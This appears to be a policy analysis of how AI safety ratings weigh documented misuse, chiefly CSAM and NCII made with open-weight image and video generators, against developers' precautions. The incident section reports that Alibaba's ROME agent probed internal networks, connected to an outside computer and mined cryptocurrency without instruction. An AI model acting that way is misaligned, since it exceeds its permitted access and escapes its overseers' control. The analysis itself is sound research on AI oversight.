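# Process-based and outcome-based rating of open-weight AI developers

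## Open-weight releases and what a rating can measure

A safety rating of an AI developer is a published judgement, usually a letter grade or a percentage, of how well the company manages the risks of its models. Several non-profit organisations now issue such ratings. Some of the companies they rate offer hosted models, which people can use only through the company's own service. Others release open-weight models by publishing the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. Anyone can then download, run and alter the model. People have used altered open-weight image generators to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), meaning sexual images of real people made or shared without their consent. A rater has to decide how much such abuse should count against the developer of the original model.

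Suppose that two developers each release an image generator in the same month. The first publishes a long account of how it removed sexual images from the training data, who tested the model, and what the testers found. Within a year, police and journalists trace a large amount of abusive imagery to altered versions of that model. The second publishes its weights without mentioning safety, and nobody records any abuse. A rater who grades preparation will rank the first developer higher, while one who grades results will favor the second, and it is not obvious which rater is correct.

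Real releases come fairly close to this. For *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), Kamachee, Casper and colleagues read the technical reports on ten families of open-weight video generators and counted how often each family turned up in searches for sexually explicit (NSFW) models and videos. Alibaba reported filtering all the training data for its Wan models, though it gave no details, and Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit videos that the searches found on CivitAI, a popular site for sharing models. The report on another family, SeedVR2, mentioned no safeguards, and the searches found almost nothing explicit connected with it. Neither result reliably measures how careful the developer was. Wan also accounted for 91% of the ordinary videos on CivitAI, so much of its share reflects its popularity. SeedVR2 restores existing footage, which probably explains its record better than any precaution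 would. The counts also include lawful material, which the researchers used as a stand-in for abuse.

### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, released in April 2022, shows how much a company can control when it hosts a model. Users had to register with a verified email address and state what they wanted the system for. OpenAI filtered their requests, blocked the names of celebrities, checked the finished images, suspended suspicious accounts and kept changing the system as problems appeared. Researchers later got some explicit images past these defences, but Kamachee and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 at scale to make NCII of particular people.

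A developer that releases weights loses nearly all of this. It has no logs, because the model runs on other people's machines, and it cannot ban anyone, because there are no accounts. It can attach a licence that forbids abuse, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but Kamachee and colleagues regard such terms as effectively unenforceable. They also note that people who downloaded Stable Diffusion could easily disable its content filter.

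The developer also can't recall an open-weight model, because people can copy and share the files indefinitely. *Beyond the binary*, a 2025 report from the Centre for Future Generations, says such models come with "no undo button". In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, a hosted model, within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of leading AI companies. Such an order would do little about weights already on thousands of private computers. People could keep sharing them, as they did in 2025 after CivitAI, a model-sharing site, banned models that depict real people. Users who had saved more than 5,000 of these models uploaded them again to Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies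 behind this kind of imagery.

Hosting a model gives a company control over it, but the company may use that control badly. From late December 2025, people used the image-editing feature of xAI's hosted model Grok to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) on a huge scale. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. xAI could still change what Grok would draw for every user at once, which no developer can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

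The missing logs would also have given raters evidence. OpenAI regularly reports on malicious uses of its systems it has found and disrupted, and the Future of Life Institute lists those reports among the company's achievements. Even a conscientious developer of an open-weight model has no comparable records. Anyone who wants to know what people did with the model must rely on outsiders such as courts, hotlines, researchers and reporters.

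Releasing weights is not a fault in itself. Stephen Casper, an AI safeguards researcher at MIT and a co-author of the video study, argued in a December 2025 talk that open-weight models spread power more widely and make much safety research possible. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, he also described their spread as permanent and impossible to monitor centrally. The video study severely criticizes several developers but does not conclude that open-weight models do more harm than good.

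### The supply chain from developer to user

Several other parties usually stand between the company that trains a model and the person who misuses it. Kamachee and colleagues divide the chain for video models into five stages and estimate the number of actors at each. Tens of developers train the original models, and tens of distribution platforms, such as Hugging Face and CivitAI, host the files. Thousands of modifiers make derivatives, which are altered versions of a released model, often specialised for one kind of picture. Hundreds of applications put a derivative behind a simple web page or app, and millions of people use those applications.

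Modifiers upload their derivatives to the platforms, where other modifiers download and alter them again, so a model in use today may be several generations removed from anything its original developer released. People with some technical skill can also download a model directly from a platform and run it at home.

An earlier policy paper, *Combatting deepfakes* (2024), describes a similar chain, with few developers and a great many users, and adds the companies that rent out computing power. Rating is practicable because a small organisation can examine a few dozen developers one by one, whereas nobody can grade millions of users. The same developers' models also turn up repeatedly. In the abusive material that *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined on one online forum, the Stable Diffusion family generated 42.4% of the images and Wan generated 66.5% of the videos.

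The people and platforms between a developer and the eventual harm make the developer's share of the blame harder to settle. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 publicly available derivatives built to imitate particular people, which together had been downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Someone separately decided to make each derivative, and each stayed available because a platform kept hosting it.

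### What a safety rating is and who uses it

The summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from documents the companies had published, and sent each company a questionnaire, which five returned. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves which indicators mattered most, and the institute averaged the grades. Other ratings are narrower. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores only twelve developers' written policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks.

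People read these grades for different reasons. A firm choosing an AI supplier wants to know whether the supplier is well run. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends the index for roughly that purpose but warns business readers that a grade does not certify any particular model. Investors and insurers can use a rating to judge whether a company's practices expose it to lawsuits. Regulators have an interest because the ratings cover some of the same subjects as their rules. Legislation already refers to the companies' safety policies, and the Future of Life Institute sets its indicators beside the relevant provisions of the EU's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois, though only as context for its reviewers.

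Developers also read the grades. On its website, the Future of Life Institute gives each company a list of changes that would raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, told TIME that such ratings might push companies to improve their internal processes. If he is right, the choice of what to count will affect what companies work on.

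### Structure, process and outcome

People who rated medical care faced the same choice long before anyone rated AI developers. In *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, Donabedian (2005) sorted the ways of judging doctors and hospitals into three approaches. AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, describes his scheme as the paradigm for measuring quality in health care.

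Structure is the setting in which care takes place: the equipment, the staff's qualifications and the hospital's organisation. For a model release, a structure measure might be whether the developer has a safety team with the authority to stop a launch. Such facts are fairly easy to collect, but using them to rate quality relies on the assumption that good arrangements lead to good care. Donabedian cites evidence from New York City that a hospital's accreditation, taken alone, had no apparent relation to the quality of its care.

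Process is what the doctor does, judged against what the profession knows to be good practice. The equivalent for a model release would be whether the developer removed sexual images from the training data before training. Donabedian thought judgements of process were less stable and less final than judgements of results, but possibly more relevant to whether someone practised properly. Judging process requires knowing what good practice is. Medicine has clinical research to establish which treatments work, but the corresponding research on model releases is at an early stage.

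Outcome is what happened to the patient: recovery, disability or death. For a release, it would be something like the number of criminal cases in which a court found that the defendant had used the model to make CSAM. Donabedian called outcomes the "ultimate validators" of quality, but he also listed reasons for caution, and most of them apply to AI. Many things besides the doctor's skill affect whether a patient recovers. A bad result does not show which step went wrong. Results can also arrive too late to be useful, sometimes by decades. The Stable Diffusion family dates from 2022 and still accounted for a large share of the images in a study published in 2026, so a grade issued in the year of release would have missed most of the outcomes.

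Donabedian also gave a warning in his article that applies directly to the two developers in the puzzle. Most studies of medical process relied on patients' records, and he asked whether the assessor was then "rating the record or the care provided". A good doctor may keep poor notes. Raters of AI companies face the same problem, because a technical report is the developer's own record of its work. When Kamachee and colleagues asked all ten video developers for more information, only the makers of CogVideoX replied. They said briefly that they had done some filtering and testing, but not how much.

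Rosenfeld, a researcher whom Donabedian discusses, separated the reasons for low marks that might reflect only bad record-keeping from those that could not. Hospitals that did badly on one count tended to do badly on the other. This is some reason to mark down a developer that doesn't disclose its practices, but Rosenfeld studied only three hospitals, which is weak evidence for a rule about AI companies.

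### Where benchmarks and red-team results belong

Much of the evidence in AI safety ratings fits none of the three categories neatly. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or requests used to score a model's answers. In a red-team exercise, people try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour and report how often they succeed. Both resemble outcomes because they produce results. The Future of Life Institute places four sets of benchmarks in a section on current harms, which it describes as covering "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". The institute acknowledges in the same report that benchmark performance does not give a comprehensive picture of harm.

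A laboratory test in which a model refuses 98 of 100 abusive requests measures the model's behavior under test conditions. It does not show whether people outside the laboratory sent the model such requests, or what they did with the answers. Donabedian described medical care as a chain in which each result is also a means to the next. He called the intermediate results "procedural end points" and classed them as process because they need the same kind of validation. He also distinguished the care a doctor gives from the doctor's capacity to give it, which an assessor can examine with made-up cases. A benchmark is a set of made-up cases, and its results are intermediate in Donabedian's sense because they come after the developer's work and before any event in the world. Their value as a sign of harm depends on how well they predict it.

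Test results predict misuse less reliably for open-weight models, because the model that is misused is often not the one that was tested. Evaluators usually send requests to the model as released and study its replies, which is a fair imitation of how people use a hosted system. But much of the misuse of open-weight models involves modified versions. To assess these, an evaluator has to fine-tune the model first, training it further on new examples as a hostile user might, and then test the altered copy. None of the ten developers in the study by Kamachee and colleagues reported doing this. Even such a test would show only what someone could do with the model.

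A rater who wants to measure actual outcomes therefore has to count recorded abuse, which is difficult for three reasons. The first is attribution. An abusive image may carry no trace of the model that made it, and even when an investigator identifies the model, its developer shares responsibility with the platform, the maker of the derivative, the operator of the application and the user. The second is counterfactual misuse. The same people would have committed some of the abuse with other tools if the developer had never released the model, so the release did not add that abuse. The third is unequal detection. Investigators find only some of the misuse, and they find a larger share of it for some models than for others. *Deepfakes on Demand* points out that many people may keep their derivatives on their own machines or share them privately. The silent developer's clean record may therefore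 mean only that investigators missed the misuse.

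## How existing ratings treat documented misuse

Most ratings of AI developers have no indicator that could count documented misuse. The main exception is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which added an indicator called Major Safety Incidents & Response in its July 2026 edition. An entry there could in principle describe abuse that people committed with a downloaded model, but none of the July entries describes any.

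### How far an incident can move the grade

The Future of Life Institute converts its reviewers' letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the numbers within each of its six domains, then averages the domains with equal weight. Misuse mainly affects the Current Harms domain. A company that raised its Current Harms grade from an F to an A+, with its other grades unchanged, would gain about 0.7 points overall.

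The Current Harms grade can change a developer's overall grade. xAI received an F in Current Harms and an overall score of 0.65, also an F. A C- in Current Harms would have raised its overall score to between 0.8 and 1.0, a D-.

Reviewers choose their own weights for the nine indicators in the domain, so a reviewer can treat a single terrible incident as decisive, which a fixed weight of one-ninth would not allow. But because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, nobody outside the panel can work out how much a particular incident lowered a company's grade.

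Few of the nine indicators fit the institute's description of the domain as one of demonstrated outcomes. Four are sets of benchmarks, and three concern the company's own practices: whether it protects its safeguards from fine-tuning, whether it watermarks its models' output, and how it handles users' data. Only the two the institute added in July, on incidents and military use, deal with events outside the laboratory.

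Benchmark results explain much of the difference in grades. The Future of Life Institute calls them the clearest dividing line in the domain, and Mistral, which did worst on all four sets, got an F. But xAI also got an F while Google DeepMind got a C, even though xAI's Grok had the same average score as Google DeepMind's Gemini on three of the sets and a better score on the fourth. Reviewers criticised xAI over the mass generation of CSAM and the use of Grok to "nudify" people, including minors. The benchmarks could not have detected this because none of them scores the images a model generates.

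This is the best evidence in the index that recorded misuse can lower a grade, but it is weaker than it looks because xAI already had an F in Current Harms in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition. That edition came out before the Grok episode and had no incident indicator, so the reviewers may only have found a new reason for the same grade. Between the two editions, Alibaba rose from D+ to C- and Z.ai from D to C-, while DeepSeek and Meta fell from D+ to D-. Companies also released new models in that time, and the panel had a new member, so we can't tell how much the new indicator contributed to these changes.

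### What the incident entries describe

The Future of Life Institute lists publicly reported incidents in which each company's AI products caused or could have caused serious harm, and describes how the company responded. The incident is an outcome and the response is a process, but the reviewers see them together and do not grade them separately.

DeepSeek's main entry concerns a database the company left open to anyone on the internet. Researchers at Wiz, a security firm, found more than a million records in it, including users' chats in plain text. DeepSeek closed it about half an hour after Wiz contacted the company but never replied. Z.ai's entry concerns its chatbot, which a Chinese government cybersecurity centre named for collecting more information than users had authorised.

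Alibaba's entry concerns an experimental agent called ROME. During a training run, it began probing internal networks, opened a connection to an outside computer and diverted processing power to mining cryptocurrency, all without being told to. Alibaba's firewall detected the activity, and the researchers described it in their paper. Mistral's entry reports that hackers stole 450 repositories of its source code and training data and threatened to leak them.

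These cases are failures of security, privacy or control inside the companies, and in Mistral's case the company was the victim. None involved someone downloading a model and using it to hurt another person. A reviewer can learn something from them about how well each firm protects its systems, but can't use them to judge what followed from releasing the weights.

The entries for hosted models are quite different. Anthropic's entry describes an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, which the company detected on its own service in September 2025 and then wrote up. OpenAI's includes a shooting in Canada in which eight people died. OpenAI employees had reportedly flagged the killer's conversations with ChatGPT months earlier. In both cases the company had records of what the user typed. A similar case involving open weights is much less likely to reach the list without such records.

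Missing logs do not explain the whole gap. The institute's staff also used press reports and outside research, and they collected evidence until 3 June 2026. *Deepfakes on Demand* and the video study by Kamachee and colleagues had both come out by then. Both studies name the model families involved, although they do not identify individual crimes as a lawsuit does.

Alibaba's C- shows how this omission can affect a grade. Alibaba makes Wan, the open-weight video family that dominated the explicit videos in the study by Kamachee and colleagues, but the Future of Life Institute's incident entry for the company does not mention Wan. Reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed" the ROME incident and with stronger benchmark results than they had expected. Those results, which reviewers used in assessing the harm done by Alibaba's products, came from Qwen3.6-max-preview, a language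 model that outsiders cannot alter because Alibaba has not released its weights. It had the highest average of any company's model on Stanford's HELM Safety, one of the four benchmark sets.

Alibaba's entry also appears to contain a mistake. It includes a survey answer saying that the company had tested its ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, held an emergency drill and set up a 24-hour duty roster, but Alibaba did not return the survey. The index's appendix lists the same measures in Z.ai's survey answer, but Z.ai's own incident entry omits them. Reviewers may have given Alibaba credit for Z.ai's preparations, but it is unclear from the published grades whether they did.

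Alibaba may not have deserved the same grade as xAI. xAI made the abusive images on its own servers for users of its own service, and could have stopped at any time. Alibaba is further removed from any abusive video, so a reviewer could reasonably hold it less responsible. But the reviewer would need to see the misuse to make that judgment, and the institute left it out of the evidence.

The institute did record other people's use of an open-weight developer's models in one place, under Military Use of AI. It lists a vehicle running on DeepSeek that the Chinese state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025, and the Chinese army's use of DeepSeek models in its hospitals. DeepSeek does not publicly acknowledge any military work. A rater can list what people did with Wan in the same way. These entries may not have affected DeepSeek's grade, since the institute reports that reviewers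 explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic.

The Future of Life Institute concedes in its section on limitations that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents "likely understates the true scope of harm". It says many harms are hard to quantify, attribute or compare across companies, and it plans to cover more of them in future. Its examples include self-harm, wrongful deaths and environmental costs, but not sexual imagery made with downloaded models.

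### Open weights as a fault and as a merit

The index considers derivatives but does not count what people do with them. Its fine-tuning indicator distinguishes between adapting a model on the developer's own platform, where the safety filters keep running, and downloading the weights and training the safeguards away. The Future of Life Institute notes that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral released the weights of their most capable models without tamper-resistant safeguards, protections meant to survive further training. Alibaba kept its best model private but released other Qwen models, also without such safeguards.

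The institute includes this indicator because people can use released weights to create uncensored or harmful versions of a model. The indicator records the opportunity for misuse, so two developers that release equally unprotected models get the same entry even if thousands of people abuse one model and nobody abuses the other. In Donabedian's terms, this is a process measure, and it is a sensible one if the aim is to encourage better safeguards.

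Two pages later, the same decision counts in the developer's favour. DeepSeek and Z.ai get credit on the privacy indicator because customers can run their best models on their own machines, where the companies cannot see the customers' data. On the watermarking indicator, all three Chinese companies get credit for labelling AI-generated content because Chinese rules require it. Those rules apply to companies providing a service, so the credit is weak evidence of whether a downloaded copy labels its output when run at home.

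Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that Mistral objected to the index as a whole, saying that the institute's approach penalises open-source efforts and that businesses using its open weights can build in whatever safety controls they need. The fine-tuning indicator does count against open-weight releases. Mistral could add that benchmarks test its model without the controls a careful business would install. But people who want to make abusive material won't install those controls, and the lack of a record of downstream misuse benefits Mistral. An index that treated open and hosted models alike would drop some of the current penalties but add evidence of downstream misuse, so Mistral's rating might not improve.

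### Ratings that score policies, plans and disclosure

SaferAI rates only companies' written safety frameworks, using the method described in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

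Recorded misuse cannot affect these scores. A company can gain credit by promising to monitor its models after release, but it loses none if the monitoring then reveals widespread abuse. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may also break its promises. Their example is xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a public summary of a model and its test results), although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues deliberately used a narrower method than SaferAI's 2024 ratings, which drew on all public documents and so could favour large companies that publish a lot. The narrower method is more consistent and easier to check, but it ignores what companies actually do.

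The rating by Stelling and colleagues also leaves out most of the open-weight developers in the AI Safety Index. Mistral and Z.ai (which they call by its older name, Zhipu) promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks but didn't, and Alibaba and DeepSeek made no such promise. All four go unrated, while Cohere, which did publish a framework, has an embarrassing public score of 8%.

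On AI Lab Watch, a site he created, Stein-Perlman (2025) scored seven companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, on actions that would make AI safer. The misuse category covered preparation to prevent catastrophic misuse "for deployments via API", meaning through a connection to a hosted model. Documented misuse by people who downloaded the weights, and so needed no such connection, did not affect the score. When he announced the scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw it mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

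Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average, both overall and in every domain. Their individual scores varied widely. IBM, whose Granite models are open-weight, scored 95, while DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26. With only five companies in the group, one score like IBM's has a large effect on the average.

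Stanford CRFM's Transparency Index rewards disclosure regardless of what is disclosed. Its criteria include whether companies publish usage data and measure their models' impact after release. A developer could therefore gain points for publishing an honest count of the abuse reports it had received, and would lose none for the abuse itself. Such disclosures would also give outcome-based raters some of the evidence they now lack.

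Two newer efforts test models directly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that uses common techniques for getting round refusals. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), published a day later, reports on a tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents, in which open-weight models fared worst. That result may be a warning about open-weight agents, but neither the index nor the tracker counts harm that has already happened.

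### Campaign lists

Campaigners are more willing to judge companies by the harm associated with them. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American advocacy group, publishes the Dirty Dozen List, which names companies and other bodies that it accuses of enabling or profiting from sexual exploitation. Documented harm is central to these accusations. A developer could in principle be listed for what people did with its released model, and so could a platform that hosts derivatives.

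The Dirty Dozen List is a set of campaign targets, not an outcome-based rating. A rating applies the same test to every company in a group and publishes the good results along with the bad. A company may be missing from the list because it has a clean record, or because the campaigners thought another target was more important or more likely to give way. The list also doesn't adjust the amount of harm for the number of people using a product, so readers can't tell whether a listed company does worse than an unlisted rival. Its entries are better treated as leads to evidence, which a rater would have to check.

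The table sets the list beside the four ratings that assess companies.

| Rating | Process items | Outcome items | Treatment of derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Testing, policies, governance, disclosure | Reported incidents; some military uses | Marks weights released without tamper-resistant safeguards; lists no abuse of derivatives |
| SaferAI | 65 criteria for written frameworks | None | Considers only what a framework promises |
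| Transparency Index | 100 indicators of disclosure | None | Can reward disclosure about use after release |
| AI Lab Watch | Companies' safety actions | None | Misuse category covers API access only |
| Dirty Dozen List | No common scale | Alleged exploitation | Could name a developer or platform; no fixed rule |

### Image and video developers

The latest editions of the four ratings all omit Stability AI, which released Stable Diffusion, and Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image models. The AI Safety Index omits them because the Future of Life Institute looks for developers of the most capable models, using the Arena leaderboard, and tries to include each leading region. Stelling and colleagues rate only companies that have published a framework on catastrophic risks, and a company that only makes image generators has less reason to write one.

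Among existing ratings, Stanford CRFM's Transparency Index comes closest to covering developers of open-weight image models. It includes Midjourney, which specializes in image generation and tied with xAI for the lowest score, 14. But Midjourney offers a hosted service, so its score doesn't show how the index would treat an open-weight image model today. The first edition, in 2023, included Stability AI, which releases open-weight image models.

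A rating can also miss abuse involving a rated company's products. The Future of Life Institute grades Alibaba, but the evidence on Alibaba's models concerns Qwen. To cover abusive imagery, a rater would have to choose which products to examine based on where the abuse occurs, as well as which model is most capable.

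## Choosing between process and outcomes by the purpose of the rating

Suppose a rater finds that people have made a lot of abusive imagery with one company's model. How the rater should treat that finding depends on how readers will use the grade. Some want to know whether the company deserves blame. Others hope the grade will push companies to take more care. An insurer or regulator may want to predict what will happen when the company releases its next model, and the public may want to know how much harm has occurred.

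The same fact can matter for one of these purposes and be irrelevant to another. For example, the popularity of Alibaba's Wan helps explain its large share of the explicit videos on CivitAI. Anyone forecasting the abuse of the next Wan model should take that popularity into account, because a widely used model will probably attract more abusers, but it should not affect a judgment of how careless Alibaba was. In medicine, *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice* similarly argues that outcomes correlate poorly with the quality of care, and that using them as a stand-in for quality is a bigger problem for some purposes than for others.

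### Blame and luck

A rating meant to assign blame should rely mainly on process measures. Most people accept, at least in the abstract, that nobody deserves blame for what they could not control. A developer controls whether it removes sexual images from its training data, but not whether a skilled modifier takes an interest in its model or a popular website builds on it.

In practice people blame one another for such things all the time. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel discussed the problem in two 1976 papers, both called *Moral Luck*. In one of Nagel's examples, a truck driver neglects to have his brakes checked. He is to blame for a death if a child runs into the road and he can't stop, but only for skipping a brake check if no child appears, although he behaved the same way in both cases. Two developers that release equally unprotected image generators are in the same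 position if abusers happen to adopt only one of the generators.

Nagel argued that a judge who set aside everything outside a person's control would have almost nothing left to assess, because luck also affects people's characters and the situations they face. Process measures depend on luck too, though to a lesser degree. A rich company can hire outside testers, and a company that starts late can copy precautions that others learned from their mistakes. Grading process removes the luck in how a release turns out, but some developers will still have had fewer precautions available to them.

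Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We expect the driver to feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, and to want to make amends. A developer that took every reasonable precaution may likewise owe something to people harmed by strangers using its model, such as help identifying the images. A rater can score this help without blaming the developer for the release.

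### How results affect judgements of a decision

Raters may find it hard to judge only process once they know the results. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) tested this in five experiments. In the first, 20 undergraduates scored 15 medical decisions from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to go ahead with heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students scored the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and -0.05 when he died.

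Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the score by 0.70 points. When Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have considered the outcome, seven said no, but their scores showed the bias anyway. The sample was small, at 20 students, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people recruited online, and outcomes again affected the ratings.

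Students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so in later experiments Baron and Hershey also used gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from -30 to 30, students rated a choice about 10 points higher when it turned out well. They also gave people more credit for declining a gamble when it would have lost. In another experiment, Baron and Hershey counted only the ratings of students who said outcomes should not matter, and still found a bias, though a smaller one.

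In the last experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was drawing cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 each. The classmate drew once from a deck with an unknown mix of colours and then once from an ordinary deck. A red card is some evidence that the unknown deck has many of them, so switching decks made sense after a loss but not after a win, and the losing classmate had decided better. But after two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

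This is a problem for the Future of Life Institute's panel, whose members read about a company's incidents and precautions together. A reviewer who has just read about the mass generation of abusive images on Grok will probably think worse of xAI's safeguards than one who has read only about the safeguards. Raters could reduce the effect by having reviewers grade each release from documents that predate it, before they see any record of misuse. However, most reviewers will already have heard of the famous cases.

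However, Baron and Hershey did not conclude that outcomes are always irrelevant. Their participants knew everything the decision-maker knew, but a judge who lacks that information can reasonably treat a bad result as a sign of a bad decision, especially when the decision-maker has a motive to deceive. According to Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, Hershey and Baron later criticised other research on judging by outcomes for not showing that it was a bias.

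Suppose that half of all developers prepare their releases carefully, and that widespread abuse follows 20% of careful releases and 60% of careless ones. A rater who sees such abuse and knows nothing else should raise the chance that the developer was careless from 50% to 75%. If the rater has already inspected the developer's filtering and testing in full, the abuse should hardly change the estimate. Outcomes are therefore most useful for judging blame when the developer has disclosed little, which is the situation most raters of open-weight developers are in.

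### Punishing hospitals for their death rates

Hospital regulators have more experience than AI raters in basing penalties on outcomes. *Use and misuse of process and outcome data in managing performance* (Lilford, Mohammed and colleagues, Lancet, 2004) warned that people often read too much into comparisons of death and illness rates by treating them as judgements on the quality of care, which can lead to capricious sanctions.

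In *Using hospital mortality rates to judge hospital performance*, Lilford and Pronovost (2010) object to basing rewards and penalties on death rates, but not to collecting the rates. They consider such penalties unjust and add, much as Donabedian did, that a death rate does not show where in the hospital the problem lies. This leaves staff feeling stigmatised and helpless. A count of abusive images likewise does not show where a developer went wrong, whereas a process score at least identifies a step that the developer could change.

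Lilford and Pronovost also think that high death rates should not trigger public inquiries. Their example is Mid Staffordshire, an English hospital trust that the health regulator investigated after noticing its death rate. But the investigation found serious failings in emergency care, which suggests that a bad outcome can justify an inspection even if it is a poor reason to punish. One hospital can't show how many false alarms the same trigger would cause. Still, when misuse of a developer's model is documented, an AI rater could examine the developer's preparation more closely and change the grade only if it finds a fault.

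### Giving developers a reason to take care

People who want ratings to change behaviour need to think about what developers will do when they expect to be graded. The legal scholar Steven Shavell studied a similar choice between liability, which resembles an outcome measure because it makes people pay for the accidents they cause, and regulation, which resembles a process measure because it requires precautions in advance.

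Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the comparison in mathematical form. A party spends an amount x on care. An accident then happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and does harm h. Society does best when each party minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

Parties that could do more harm should therefore take more care. Under liability, however, each party minimises a different sum:

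x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

Here q is the chance that anyone sues after the harm, and y is the party's total assets, which limit what it can pay. A developer that could cause $100 million of harm, but has only $20 million and faces a one in ten chance of a suit, will take only as much care as if the harm were $2 million.

Regulation avoids this problem, because everyone must meet the standard whether or not harm follows. But Shavell's regulator doesn't know how much harm each party could do, so it sets one standard for all. Low-risk parties then spend too much on care and high-risk parties too little. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations that should decide between the two systems: who knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the harm, whether it would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

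The same reasoning applies to grades, although a grade is not a fine. For a rating, q is the chance that someone records a case of misuse and traces it to the developer, and y is the most the company could lose from a bad grade. Both are probably low for open-weight models, which favours process measures. Shavell noted that polluters may escape suits because their harm is hard to trace or is spread over many people, and both conditions hold for abusive imagery. His point about knowledge often favours outcome measures, because a developer understands its own model better than a rater does and may think of precautions that aren't on any checklist. But a rater who has followed the abuse of many models may understand the danger better than a company releasing its first model.

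Shavell's main conclusion was that society should usually use liability and regulation together. High-risk parties then do more than the standard requires, and the regulator can set a lower standard than it would need without liability. But if q or y is low enough, liability adds nothing to regulation. A rater who counts misuse to give developers an incentive therefore assumes that they expect investigators to trace a fair amount of it.

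Counting misuse could also discourage developers from helping investigators. If a company marked its model's images so that police could identify them, its misuse count would rise, while a less helpful rival's would stay low. A rater can offset this by crediting the marking as a process item, but the credit would have to outweigh the damage to the company's rating from the cases the marking exposes.

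### Careful work and paperwork

Process measures give developers good incentives only if raters can tell real precautions from paperwork. A company can describe a testing programme that barely exists, or run a real one that has little effect on misuse. Psychologists have studied a related problem, comparing process accountability, in which people must justify how they reached a decision, with outcome accountability, in which they answer only for the result. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the extensive research on how having to answer to others affects people's judgements.

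Most of the laboratory results favour process. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe experiments in which people who had to justify their methods were less likely to keep putting money into failing projects and were better at estimating probabilities. But they doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. Participants usually had to think carefully because they didn't know which methods the evaluators preferred, whereas employees usually do know and can protect themselves by following the approved procedure even when it is a bad one. They also discuss "cosmetic compliance", in which people only pretend to follow the rules. A developer that has read a published list of rating criteria is much more like the employees than the participants.

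*Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, supports this concern. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise information acceptable to the people they answered to over more accurate information.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest experiment in this field, which tested the two kinds of accountability over ten months. In it, 1,850 people forecast political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. The researchers trained all of them in good forecasting practice, then randomly assigned each person to be scored on accuracy, process or an equal mix of the two.

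Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. When they averaged the forecasts within each group, the outcome group scored 0.277, the mixed group 0.297 and the process group 0.330. The outcome group's lead over the process group tended to grow over time. The differences between individual forecasters were much smaller. The process group was better at sharing what it knew. Its written explanations persuaded readers to change their forecasts 10.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group.

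Half of each process score in this experiment came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in the three previous years, such as updating forecasts often and citing sources, and half came from trained readers' ratings of the forecasters' explanations. Rewarding forecasters for these scores still produced less accurate forecasts than rewarding accuracy. Raters of AI developers know less about which precautions reduce misuse than these researchers knew about forecasting, so they run a greater risk of rewarding the wrong ones.

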